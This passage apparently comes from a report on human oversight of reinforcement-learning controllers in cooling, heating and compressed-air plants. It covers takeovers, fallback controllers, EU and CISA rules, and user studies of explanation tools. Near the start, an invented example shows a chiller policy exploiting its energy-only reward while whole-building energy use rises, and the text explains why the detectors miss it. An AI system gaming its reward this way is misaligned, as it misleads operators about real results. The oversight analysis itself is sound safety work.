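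The hardest faults to detect occur when a policy exploits a flaw in its reward under familiar conditions. In an invented example, the reward counts only the energy that a building's chiller plant uses. The policy learns to send slightly warmer water, still within its limit. The plant's power falls from 500 to 470 kW, but the fans that blow air past the water pipes have to work harder, and their power rises from 200 to 245 kW. The reward improves even though the building uses 15 kW more.

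None of the five comparisons would reveal this if the detectors received only data from the plant. The water is within its limit, the weather is normal, and the forecasts of plant energy are accurate. Comparisons with the baseline controller and with past behaviour show a change, but the change looks like the reason for the savings.

A more sensitive detector would not help. If the monitored numbers look the same whether the policy is exploiting the reward or genuinely saving energy, the detector will raise alarms equally often in both cases. Then $c=f$ in the formula above, and the probability of a fault is $p$ both before and after an alarm.

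The operator needs a measurement that is not included in the reward, in this case the electricity use of the whole building. At Kuaishou, it was the share of videos from content farms. This method works only if someone thinks of the right measurement first.

Staff may recognise a problem that they could not have listed in advance, as happened at the BCOOLER sites. It therefore makes sense to also show experienced staff a random sample of ordinary hours, including many without alarms, with data from the rest of the building. If a flaw affects 10% of hours, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one affected hour, although the reviewer still has to recognise the flaw.

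## What makes a human takeover work

An alarm or a sharp-eyed reviewer can only start a takeover. Someone then has to get the plant safely out of the learned controller's hands, and eventually back into them. This takes six steps, and each needs different information:

| Step | What the operator needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That something has changed, and which controller is in charge | The change is slow, or the operator has learned to ignore alarms |
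| Judge | Results for the whole plant, and any recent repairs or sensor faults | The operator takes an improvement for a fault, or the reverse |
| Decide | Where the plant is heading under each controller | The operator waits too long, or takes over when waiting was safer |
| Transfer | Who now commands each valve and machine | Some equipment still follows the learned controller |
| Run | Stored heat, running machines, and how soon others can start | The operator is out of practice, or the fallback doesn't suit the situation |
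| Return | Whether someone has fixed the cause, and whether the policy has trained on these conditions | The learned controller resumes by itself and the fault comes back |

If each of the six steps independently worked 95% of the time, all six would work 74% of the time ($0.95^6$). Perfect alarms would raise this to 77%. These figures are only a rough guide because real steps are not independent, since a tired operator is likely to be slow at all of them.

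Taking over can also do harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that good oversight should also reduce the risks people introduce by intervening. The operator therefore has to compare how the plant would do under the learned controller with how it would do under the fallback, which may be worse even when the plant looks bad now.

### What happens to people who mostly watch

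The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay based on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies. The operator must then do the hardest part of the job without the everyday practice that would help with it.

Bainbridge distinguished between losing manual skill and not knowing the plant's current state. Operators who ran processes by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency may not have that long.

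Good automatic control can also hide a growing fault. Suppose a partly blocked valve lets less and less water through. The controller opens it wider to compensate, so the flow looks normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An operator who sees only the flow gets no warning, so the screen should also show how far the controller has opened the valve.

**Situation awareness** means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how automation affects it. Volunteers made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. The system then failed, and they had to decide by themselves.

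Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Awareness fell most under full automation and less when people still took part in the decisions. The loss mainly affected how well people understood the information, not whether they had seen it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching the automation's solution.

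If this carries over to control rooms, operators will be less prepared after automation, even with the same screen they had before. That would also be a reason to return to advisory mode now and then, so that staff have to think about each action again. But the experiment used a short, simple task, and plant operators with years of experience may lose less.

People can also be wrong about what the automation is currently doing, which is called mode confusion. Sarter and Woods gave airline pilots a simulated flight designed to expose such errors (*Pilot Interaction With Cockpit Automation II*, 1994). The pilots could operate the flight management system in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding could cause trouble in unusual, urgent ones.

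Operators can easily make the same mistake with a learned controller, which may be controlling normally, experimenting, waiting to resume or sending commands that another layer changes. If it resumes automatically, as in the German heating network, the policy could suddenly start counteracting adjustments that an operator had begun making under the old rules. The screen should always show which controller is in charge and what would cause that to change.

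**Over-reliance.** *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses *automation bias*, in which people accept a system's output instead of looking for information themselves. The paper points out that turning to other tasks is rational when a system is reliable. A long period without bad consequences can then lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

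Reliable systems also give operators less practice at handling faults. If a plant has one fault a year and five rotating shift teams, each team will face a fault about once every five years. Practising with deliberately introduced errors can help people recognise later ones, but Sterz and colleagues note that training and showing confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits.

Accountability can also help or hinder a takeover. Operators who will have to explain a missed fault may pay closer attention, but Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after every override may lead them to avoid overriding the system at all. A company could reduce this risk by requiring the same short note whether the operator takes over or decides not to.

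### Control-room staff and learning-based assistants

Researchers have begun to test how people work alongside reinforcement learning, though mostly with systems that advise. For *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 people in a simulated control room for formaldehyde production. One group worked without an AI assistant. The other had one that combined reinforcement learning with a model of cause and effect built from expert knowledge. It detected abnormal conditions and recommended procedures, including specific values to enter.

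The assistant improved performance and reduced workload. The paper is less consistent about awareness. Its abstract reports an increase, while its introduction warns of a potential decrease and of over-reliance. This is possibly because the researchers measured awareness in two ways, using a questionnaire that asks people to rate their own awareness and a method that tests it with questions about the situation. A person following good advice could feel well informed without knowing where the pressure is heading.

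To study takeovers, it would be more useful to withdraw the assistant partway through an emergency, much as Endsley and Kiris did with their expert system. Better performance with the assistant is weak evidence of how well people would cope after losing it.

Abbas and colleagues also used plant data and participants' actions to predict, with 95.8% accuracy, who would handle an emergency successfully. They propose that a future version could take control and ask for approval when a person seems likely to fail. This might help someone facing dozens of alarms, but it would add a transfer of control from the operator to the system, which the operator would also have to notice.

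Getting someone's attention may be the easiest step to improve. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared ways of alerting people supervising self-driving ground vehicles and drones. Tactile alerts, with or without visual ones, improved awareness over visual alerts alone without adding to workload. Awareness was again self-rated, so the result doesn't establish that people would have taken over more successfully.

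**AI4REALNET**, an EU-funded project, develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's work up to September 2025, describes three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. The project has built a shared operator interface that displays recommendations and measures of the AI's performance.

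*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that reinforcement learning agents had done well in competitions on simulated grids but were not robust or trustworthy enough for real-time operation. One important reason was that developers had paid too little attention to working with human operators.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), a paper from the project, describes Marot and colleagues' proposal for an assistant that sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. AI4REALNET (2026) lists an alarm function alongside the reinforcement learning agents on its platform. An early alarm gives the operator some of the time Bainbridge's operators used to get a feel for the process. The alarm can't help when the agent is confident and wrong, as BCOOLER's networks could be.

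The project is also developing "what-if" displays. These could help with the decision step if they showed the operator what would probably happen under the agent, the fallback and manual control. If they showed only the agent's plan, the operator couldn't compare it with the alternatives.

To evaluate this, the project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with simulated failures and cyberattacks, and written protocols for measuring workload and trust. Its report covering the period to September 2025 describes these methods but gives no results from operators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists a separate 2025 user-experience study of a tool for managing grid congestion, so testing with users has begun. But people can like and trust a tool and still be unable to manage when it fails. The simulated failures would be a good way to measure how often and how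 quickly operators recover the grid after an agent stops working.

### When the fallback cannot cope

A working stop button helps only if the fallback controller can run the plant from the plant's current state. Engineers usually tune and test a rule-based controller under the conditions it produces itself, but a learned policy can move the plant into states in which that controller has never run.

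The numbers in the following example are invented. A heating network has two 500 kW boilers and a hot-water tank that can store 2,000 kWh of heat. The rule-based controller keeps the tank between 50% and 90% full. When demand rises, it starts one boiler at once and waits an hour before starting the second, to avoid unnecessary starts. During that hour, the tank supplies the remaining heat.

The learned policy has found that a cooler tank wastes less heat. It lets the tank fall to 10% by late afternoon, then starts both boilers at 17:00, just as evening demand rises to 900 kW. One day an operator sees the tank at 10%, a level nobody has seen before, and presses the stop button at 17:00. The rules take over:

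| | Tank at the rules' usual minimum | Tank as the policy left it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored heat at 17:00 | 1,000 kWh | 200 kWh |
| Demand | 900 kW | 900 kW |
| Heat from the first boiler | 500 kW | 500 kW |
| Stored heat at 18:00 | 600 kWh | None since 17:30 |
| Heat the buildings didn't get | None | 200 kWh |

If the operator had done nothing, the policy would have started both boilers and met the demand. The low tank level prompted the takeover and also caused it to fail. A smooth transfer like Google's would prevent sudden jumps in the commands, but it couldn't replace the heat missing from the tank.

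An engineer can calculate in advance whether the fallback would cope. If $E_0$ is the stored heat at the moment of takeover, $D(t)$ the demand and $P(t)$ the heat that the fallback would supply, the tank must satisfy

$$E_0\ge\max_{\tau\ge 0}\int_0^{\tau}\bigl(D(t)-P(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The integral is the net heat the tank has had to supply by time $\tau$. In the example it peaks at 400 kWh after an hour, when the second boiler starts. A tank holding 1,000 kWh has a margin of 600 kWh, while one holding 200 kWh is 200 kWh short. This margin would be more useful on the operator's screen than the tank level alone, because it shows whether the stored heat would be enough if the operator took over now.

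The operator can avoid the shortage by starting both boilers by hand before switching to the rules or, if the fault isn't urgent, by leaving the policy in control until the tank has refilled. After switching, the operator still has half an hour to start the second boiler before the tank runs dry, but will know to do so only if the screen shows that the rules aren't keeping up with demand.

A constraint that keeps at least 400 kWh in the tank before the evening peak would be more reliable. That is 20% of its capacity, so the policy could still run the tank much lower than the rules do. Lui Sha described a general version of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complicated controller may run only while the system is in a region of states from which a simpler, trusted controller could recover it. The simpler controller takes over before the system leaves that region.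 The engineer has to know where the region ends, which is fairly easy for a tank but much harder for a chemical plant.

Years of good performance by the fallback rules don't prove that they can recover from a nearly empty tank, because the tank never gets that low under those rules. Engineers can test this in a simulator by starting the fallback from states the learned policy has actually reached. BCOOLER's daily alternation with the baseline controller tested it in real plants, because the baseline controller repeatedly took over from whatever state BCOOLER had left. However, if the switch always happens at the same hour, it tests only the states typical of that hour.

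Returning control to the policy has the same problem in reverse. If the policy never trained with an empty tank, its first actions after the incident may be poor. An automatic return can also create a cycle in which the policy drives the temperature out of its band, the rules restore it, and the policy resumes and drives it out again. Each episode might look too brief to investigate. Limiting automatic returns, for example to one a day unless a person approves another, would make the pattern visible.

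### What current rules require

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and they call such choices "pseudo-options".
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the available interventions and what each would lead to.
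- *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and follow through with it. Someone exhausted, or too bored to pay attention, may lack it.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

In the heating example, the operator had good intentions and a working button, but lacked epistemic access because nothing on the screen showed that the heat would run out under the rules. The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, not an experiment, but they are a useful checklist for comparing rules.

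Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs and override them. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

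Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in the supply of heating or electricity
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products

Most systems already in service by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Machinery, which includes many robots, is now handled separately. The Commission must add matching requirements under the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

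Many learned controllers may fall outside Article 14. The amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes draft examples that classify a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not a program that forecasts energy demand for a grid. A controller that only saves energy in a cooling plant would probably fall outside Article 14 too. A controller that could leave homes without heat in winter seems harder to classify.

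**Guidance for operational technology.** *Operational technology* is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in it, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It deals with takeovers in more practical detail than Article 14:

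| Condition | Article 14 | CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Override outputs, or stop the system in a safe state | Return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for doing so |
| Epistemic access | Understand limits, monitor operation, interpret outputs | Log inputs and outputs, define safe operating bounds, check the AI against other sensors |
| Self-control | Stay aware of automation bias | Keep manual skills, and reduce false alarms that distract staff |
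| Fitting intentions | No direct requirement | Define who is responsible for what |

The entries for the last two conditions match them only loosely. Sterz and colleagues note that the law does little to address intentions directly, although large fines encourage compliance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that employers can help by making the job motivating and satisfying, which is difficult when the job is mainly watching a controller that almost never fails.

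Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14's list for covering a system's outputs but not its inputs. Nobody could judge the chiller's 47°F setpoint, for example, without knowing about the sensors behind it. CISA recommends logging inputs and training staff to check the AI against independent readings, or even their own senses. It also recommends recording actions taken by the AI under the AI's own identity, which would help an investigator work out whether the policy, the rules or a person had moved a valve.

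Neither document explicitly requires anyone to check that the fallback can handle the state in which the learned controller leaves the system. CISA comes closest by telling operators to plan for new kinds of failure, including how to bypass or replace the AI. But its example of a threshold for returning to conventional control is a drop in the AI's performance or safety. In the heating example, the buildings were warm and energy use was low until the takeover, so such a threshold would not have revealed the problem. The company would need a separate minimum for the stored heat that the fallback requires.

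CISA also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that a lack of explanations can lengthen recovery. It encourages companies to explore tools that make AI decisions easier to understand. These tools mainly serve developers, however, and CISA leaves open whether they are adequate for operational technology.

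## Explanations added after training and tests of them with people

CISA's doubt about explanation tools raises two separate issues: whether an explanation is true of the policy, and whether it helps a person do the job better. Most of these tools produce a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a policy's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. They answer different questions:

| Question | Method | What the program does | What the person sees |
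|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Saliency, SHAP | Changes or replaces inputs and measures the effect on the output | A heat map, or a bar for each input |
| Which goals favoured this action? | Reward decomposition | Predicts each kind of reward separately | A bar for each goal |
| What would have changed the action? | Counterfactual | Looks for a similar situation in which the policy acts differently | A changed reading or picture |
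| What does the policy usually do? | Behaviour summary | Picks typical or critical moments from recordings | Short clips or charts |

### Which inputs mattered

A *saliency* method measures how strongly a policy's output depends on each part of its input. If the input is an image, the program can blur one patch at a time and record how much the output changes, which produces a heat map. If the input is a list of sensor readings, it can calculate a gradient instead:

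$$g_j(s)=\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

This is how fast the policy's output $\pi(s)$ changes when reading $s_j$ changes slightly and the other readings stay the same.

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss an obvious cause. Suppose a policy runs a fan at full speed because the room is at 35 °C. It would still run the fan at full speed at 34.9 °C, so the gradient with respect to temperature is zero.

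SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) avoids this problem by comparing the current situation with a set of reference situations. It divides the difference in output among the inputs:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\bigl[f_{S\cup\{j\}}(s)-f_S(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the share of input $j$, $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that excludes $j$. The program calculates $f_S(s)$, the policy's average output, by keeping the current values of the inputs in $S$ and filling in the others from the reference situations. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the program could add the inputs.

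In an invented example, a policy sets a fan's speed from the room temperature and the forecast demand:

| Inputs at their current values | Average fan speed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Temperature only | 62% |
| Demand only | 58% |
| Both | 80% |

Temperature adds 12 points if the program includes it first and 22 if it includes it second, so its share is the average, 17. Demand adds 8 points if included first and 18 if second, so its share is 13. The two shares add up to the 30-point difference between 50% and 80%. BCOOLER's 50 measurements would form about 10¹⁵ groups, so programs use a sample of them.

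The values SHAP fills in can create situations that never occur, such as a summer temperature with a winter night's demand, and the policy's output in those situations may mean little. SHAP also explains only the policy, so if a thermometer reads too high, temperature may get a tall bar, but the chart won't show that the reading is wrong.

### Which goals favoured the action

*Reward decomposition* splits the reward into kinds that people recognise and learns a value function for each. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, give the relationship as

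$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the future reward of kind $c$ that the controller expects after action $a$ in situation $s$. Engineers usually have to build this in during training, so strictly speaking it isn't an addition to a finished policy. BCOOLER's separate predictions of energy use and constrained measurements offer something similar.

Suppose a cooling controller can keep one chiller running or start a second. With invented numbers, in points of reward:

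| Goal | Keep one chiller | Start a second | Advantage of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −50 | −46 | +4 |
| Temperature risk | −11 | −2 | +9 |
| Wear | −1 | −8 | −7 |
| Total | −62 | −56 | +6 |

The controller starts the second chiller. The last column is what Saulières calls a reward difference explanation. A shorter version keeps only enough advantages to outweigh the disadvantages. Here, the lower temperature risk (+9) is enough to outweigh the wear (−7), so the operator could read just that comparison in a single line.

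This lets an operator dispute a specific figure. For example, the wear figure is out of date if a technician has just fitted a starter that makes starts much gentler. But all the goals must be measured in the same unit, and the BCOOLER team found it very hard to get people to put a price on breaking a limit. A cost that the designers left out of the reward, such as the electricity used by a building's fans, has no bar.

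### What would have changed it, and what usually happens

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a situation, as close as possible to the real one, in which the policy would have done something else:

$$\min_{s'}\;d(s,s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(s')=b$$

Here $s$ is the real situation, $s'$ is the alternative, $d$ measures how different they are, and $b$ is the action the operator expected. In the cooling example, the answer might be that the controller would have kept one chiller if the forecast demand had been 860 kW instead of 900 kW. An operator who knows that tonight's conference has been cancelled can correct the forecast.

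An operator can't act on a counterfactual explanation that requires the outdoor air to be 4 °C cooler. Saulières points to the related field of *algorithmic recourse*, where some methods minimise the effort a person would need to make the change, rather than the size of the change in the inputs. Few reinforcement learning methods do anything similar.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, produce a counterfactual as a picture:

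1. The user names the action they expected.
2. A learned model of the environment predicts what would have followed.
3. A second model, trained on the same records in reverse order, works backwards from that outcome to the situation that should have come before it.
4. The program shows this picture next to what the agent actually saw.

**Behaviour summaries** cover longer periods. A well-known method called HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments when the choice of action matters most, according to the value function:

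$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The chiller decision above scores 6. A moment when the best action was worth −20 and the worst −70 would score 50 and be more likely to appear in the summary. Because the moments are chosen using the value function, a summary can leave out faults that aren't reflected in its estimates. It could also miss a slow pattern, such as the second heat and power unit in Darmstadt never running, because no single moment stands out.

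### Claims that researchers drew from saliency maps

Saliency heat maps make it easy to invent an explanation for what a policy is doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, all about agents playing Atari video games. Forty of the claims proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

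Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a popular claim was that agents learn to aim at gaps in the wall. The saliency map did highlight the area around a gap. But when they moved the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened if the gap moved left and strengthened if it moved right, so the gap's location seemed to matter as well as the gap itself.

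In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse each time, by varying amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The saliency map correctly identified something the agent depended on, but didn't show how the agent depended on it or when that would cause trouble. The third claim, that nearby enemies are more salient, had almost no support even in the original recordings.

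Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. An engineer can use one to decide what to test next. Shift staff can't run those tests, so they would have to rely on the map alone.

In an earlier test, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) asked people whether a saliency map matched a Pac-Man clip they had just watched. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. People can evidently learn to match maps to scenes, but they could do this without understanding why the agent moved as it did.

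### Reward bars and saliency maps with lay users

Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars in a laboratory study of 124 people, none of whom had studied computer science or AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

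People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was also significant (p = 0.012). The evidence for a difference was weaker for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw in the agent's predictions. The agent expected heavy losses from attacking friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these values while still exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. After training, it attacked friends only when it had no other option, so the flaw was hard to see from its actions.

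The accuracy of predictions, however, varied greatly from one decision to the next and did not improve over the session. At three of the decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Some of those with both were trying to take everything into account, while the others used a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened to work. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Everyone had at least eight minutes per decision, whereas BCOOLER makes a new decision every five minutes.

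A person can therefore give a better general account of a controller without being better at predicting its next move. Of the five questions that operators face, the reward bars helped most with "is this a fault?" and helped little with "what will it do next?"

### Liking an explanation and doing better with it

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings measure opinions and that researchers should also test what people can do, for example whether they can predict an action, identify a goal or work out what would change a decision.

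Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared users' ratings with their performance. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or dying as soon as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them moments from the game with an explanation, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing at random would be correct 25% of the time.

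| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Predicted rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

Ratings would have been a poor guide for a company choosing between these explanations. People rated the one-line description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although those who read it did little better than guessing. They rated the predicted rewards lowest, although these came second on accuracy. That second place was due in large part to one goal. Only the agent that was trying to die had negative predicted rewards, so the minus sign was enough for people to identify it.

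With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that neural networks rely on different parts of the picture for a goal than the parts people think matter. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and some said the survey was confusing, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that ratings did not match accuracy.

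The best explanation in this test was also the simplest. It only showed what the agent had done before in a similar situation. A plant's historical records could supply the same kind of example. An operator puzzled by a chiller start could see the last five times weather and demand were similar, and what happened over the following hours.

Singh and colleagues found that their counterfactual pictures made people much better at finding faults. They showed 70 people recruited online a video and four snapshots of an agent failing to make coffee in a Minecraft-like world because the researchers had changed something. One group of 37 also saw a picture of what the agent had expected beside each snapshot. All the participants had to pick the right object and the right problem from lists, with a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing both correctly.

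| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unimportant object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 5.1 times as high with the pictures. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per case, which would be fast enough for many control-room alarms.

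This is the strongest result among the recent studies, but the set-up suited the method. The researchers deliberately trained agents that could not cope with any change, then changed one thing. They made sure one of the four snapshots showed the moment the agent went wrong. In a plant, someone would first have to find that moment among thousands, and the cause might lie in the reward or a sensor rather than a missing object. Singh and colleagues hope such pictures will help people steer an agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not test this.

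The pictures helped people in this study, and those who had them also reported higher satisfaction, lower mental workload and more trust. The extra trust is a little worrying, because they had just watched the agent fail four times. But they may have meant that they trusted the explanation tool rather than the agent, since at least one survey statement was about "the tool".

Other studies give a mixed picture:

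- *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measured how well people worked alongside a learned agent on a fast-paced task. In a comparison of 38 people, those who received explanations scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who did not (d = −0.51, p = 0.136). With so few people, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.2 standard deviations worse to 0.2 better. People who heard spoken explanations seemed to improve fastest, but their best scores were no higher.
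- *xSRL* (2024) asked 270 people to judge safe and unsafe agents. With explanations of single actions, their answers were right 69% of the time for safe agents and 48% for unsafe ones. Adding an explanation of the whole policy raised these figures to 77% and 60%. Spotting the unsafe agent remained harder, and for a supervisor that is the more important half of the job.
- In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more questions correctly about what a team of search-and-rescue agents would do, and gave higher ratings, than they did with an older kind of explanation.

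Explanations written by language models add another risk because they can be fluent but false. The 29 participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had to predict an agent's next move and judge whether each explanation contained anything made up. An operator would have to do both at once during an alarm.

### A compressed-air controller

None of those studies involved industrial equipment. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied three explanation methods to a policy for a tool factory's compressed-air system. The system has three 30 kW compressors, one of them fixed-speed, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The policy receives the pressure, a demand forecast up to 25 seconds ahead, and the current level of each compressor.

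The researchers trained the policy in a simulator set up with factory measurements and checked it against about two weeks of factory records. On one representative day, the policy would have used about 4% less energy than the installed controller by keeping the pressure lower. They leave real deployment and longer comparisons to future work.

**Input probing** was the easiest method to interpret. The researchers fixed the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step and plotted the policy's output. With one compressor, the output rose smoothly. With three, it jumped at certain levels of demand, as if the policy were bringing in another compressor. An operator could read from such a chart the demand at which the next compressor should start.

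Gradients and SHAP mostly agreed. Pressure mattered most in every set-up, usually followed by the first forecast value. Low pressure and high expected demand both pushed the output up, as an engineer would hope. But in one set-up with three compressors, SHAP ranked the current level of a compressor above the first forecast value, while gradients ranked it below. An operator who saw only one of the charts would not know that the order depended on the method.

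The team also ran SHAP on a policy trained for only five rounds in that set-up. The same compressor's level now ranked first, ahead of pressure. An odd ranking can therefore be a sign of a bad policy, but the fully trained policy also showed a milder form of this oddity. Bezold and colleagues say that such charts are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well, so they can't replace a performance test.

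Their SHAP charts also explain the sum of the outputs for all the compressors. If the policy moved 20 points of load from one compressor to another, the sum would stay the same, so the charts would not explain the change. An operator would be most likely to ask about that kind of change.

The reward as published penalises energy use, pressure above a reference value and excessive switching, but not low pressure, so the best policy would be to switch everything off. The trained policy clearly doesn't do this, so the real program presumably includes another term or rule. SHAP shows that low pressure makes this policy produce more air, but not which goal is responsible. Reward decomposition would have prompted that question immediately.

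Bezold and colleagues report no user study or involvement of plant operators. They judged for themselves whether the policy's behaviour was physically plausible, and concluded that this supports its use in industry. Their work is a good example of engineers inspecting a policy before deployment, but it provides no evidence on whether the charts would help the factory's staff notice a fault or decide when to take over.

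### Whom researchers study, and whom they neglect

Saulières' survey suggests that this is normal. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that it counts, all from 2024 or earlier, only 55 (23%) tested their method with users, and the same number compared it with another explanation method. Saulières calls for more user tests and comparisons, better measures of quality, and purpose-built user interfaces.

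The survey describes the needs of the research field and does not break down its participants by occupation. Nearly all the studies described above used students or people recruited online, who played or watched games. Saulières cites a distinction by Doshi-Velez and Kim between tests with experts doing their real task and tests with lay people. Almost all the evidence comes from tests with lay people.

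Researchers have also done little work on explaining sequences of actions. Saulières counts only 13 works that do this, compared with 176 that explain a whole policy and 90 that explain a single action. Operators often need explanations of sequences, for example to find out what the controller will do before the evening peak. One method that Saulières helped to develop shows the best, worst and most probable sequences that could follow an action. This could help an operator decide whether to take over, if engineers have a good enough model of the plant to generate the sequences.

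Saliency maps, the most common way to explain single actions by their inputs, need an image as input, whereas a plant controller usually receives a list of readings. SHAP and gradients are the natural substitutes, but the user studies above tested neither on plant data.

Defenders of these tools can reasonably reply that it is unfair to judge them by whether they help shift staff in the middle of an incident. Gyevnar and Towers separate *debugging*, which developers do before deployment or after a fault, from *teaming*, in which people work with the controller while it runs. They point out that an explanation designed for debugging may help a researcher but be useless to an end user. An engineer who is debugging has days to rerun the policy in a simulator and test ideas drawn from a saliency map. The BCOOLER team found a serious fault this way with unit tests, which are a form of input probing.

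The reply is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. Towers and colleagues designed their task to resemble debugging, and three of the four explanations did poorly. Their participants were not engineers, so the reply could still be right, but participants' self-reported age, education and knowledge of AI and the game did little to predict their accuracy.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used a task closer to what engineers do. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI had to find which event made a simulated driving agent switch to a different policy, such as one that tried to hit other cars. Eight of them could request clips of particular behaviour, while the other five watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

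A similar test with control engineers would need many more people. If 40% of them could find a planted fault unaided and 70% could with an explanation, a study would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few plants employ 80 control engineers, which may be one reason researchers recruit online. Giving each engineer several faults, as Singh and colleagues did with their four coffee recipes, would reduce the number needed. The comparison group should have the ordinary trend charts and the baseline controller's choices, because an engineer would otherwise use those.

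## Policies that people can read and edit

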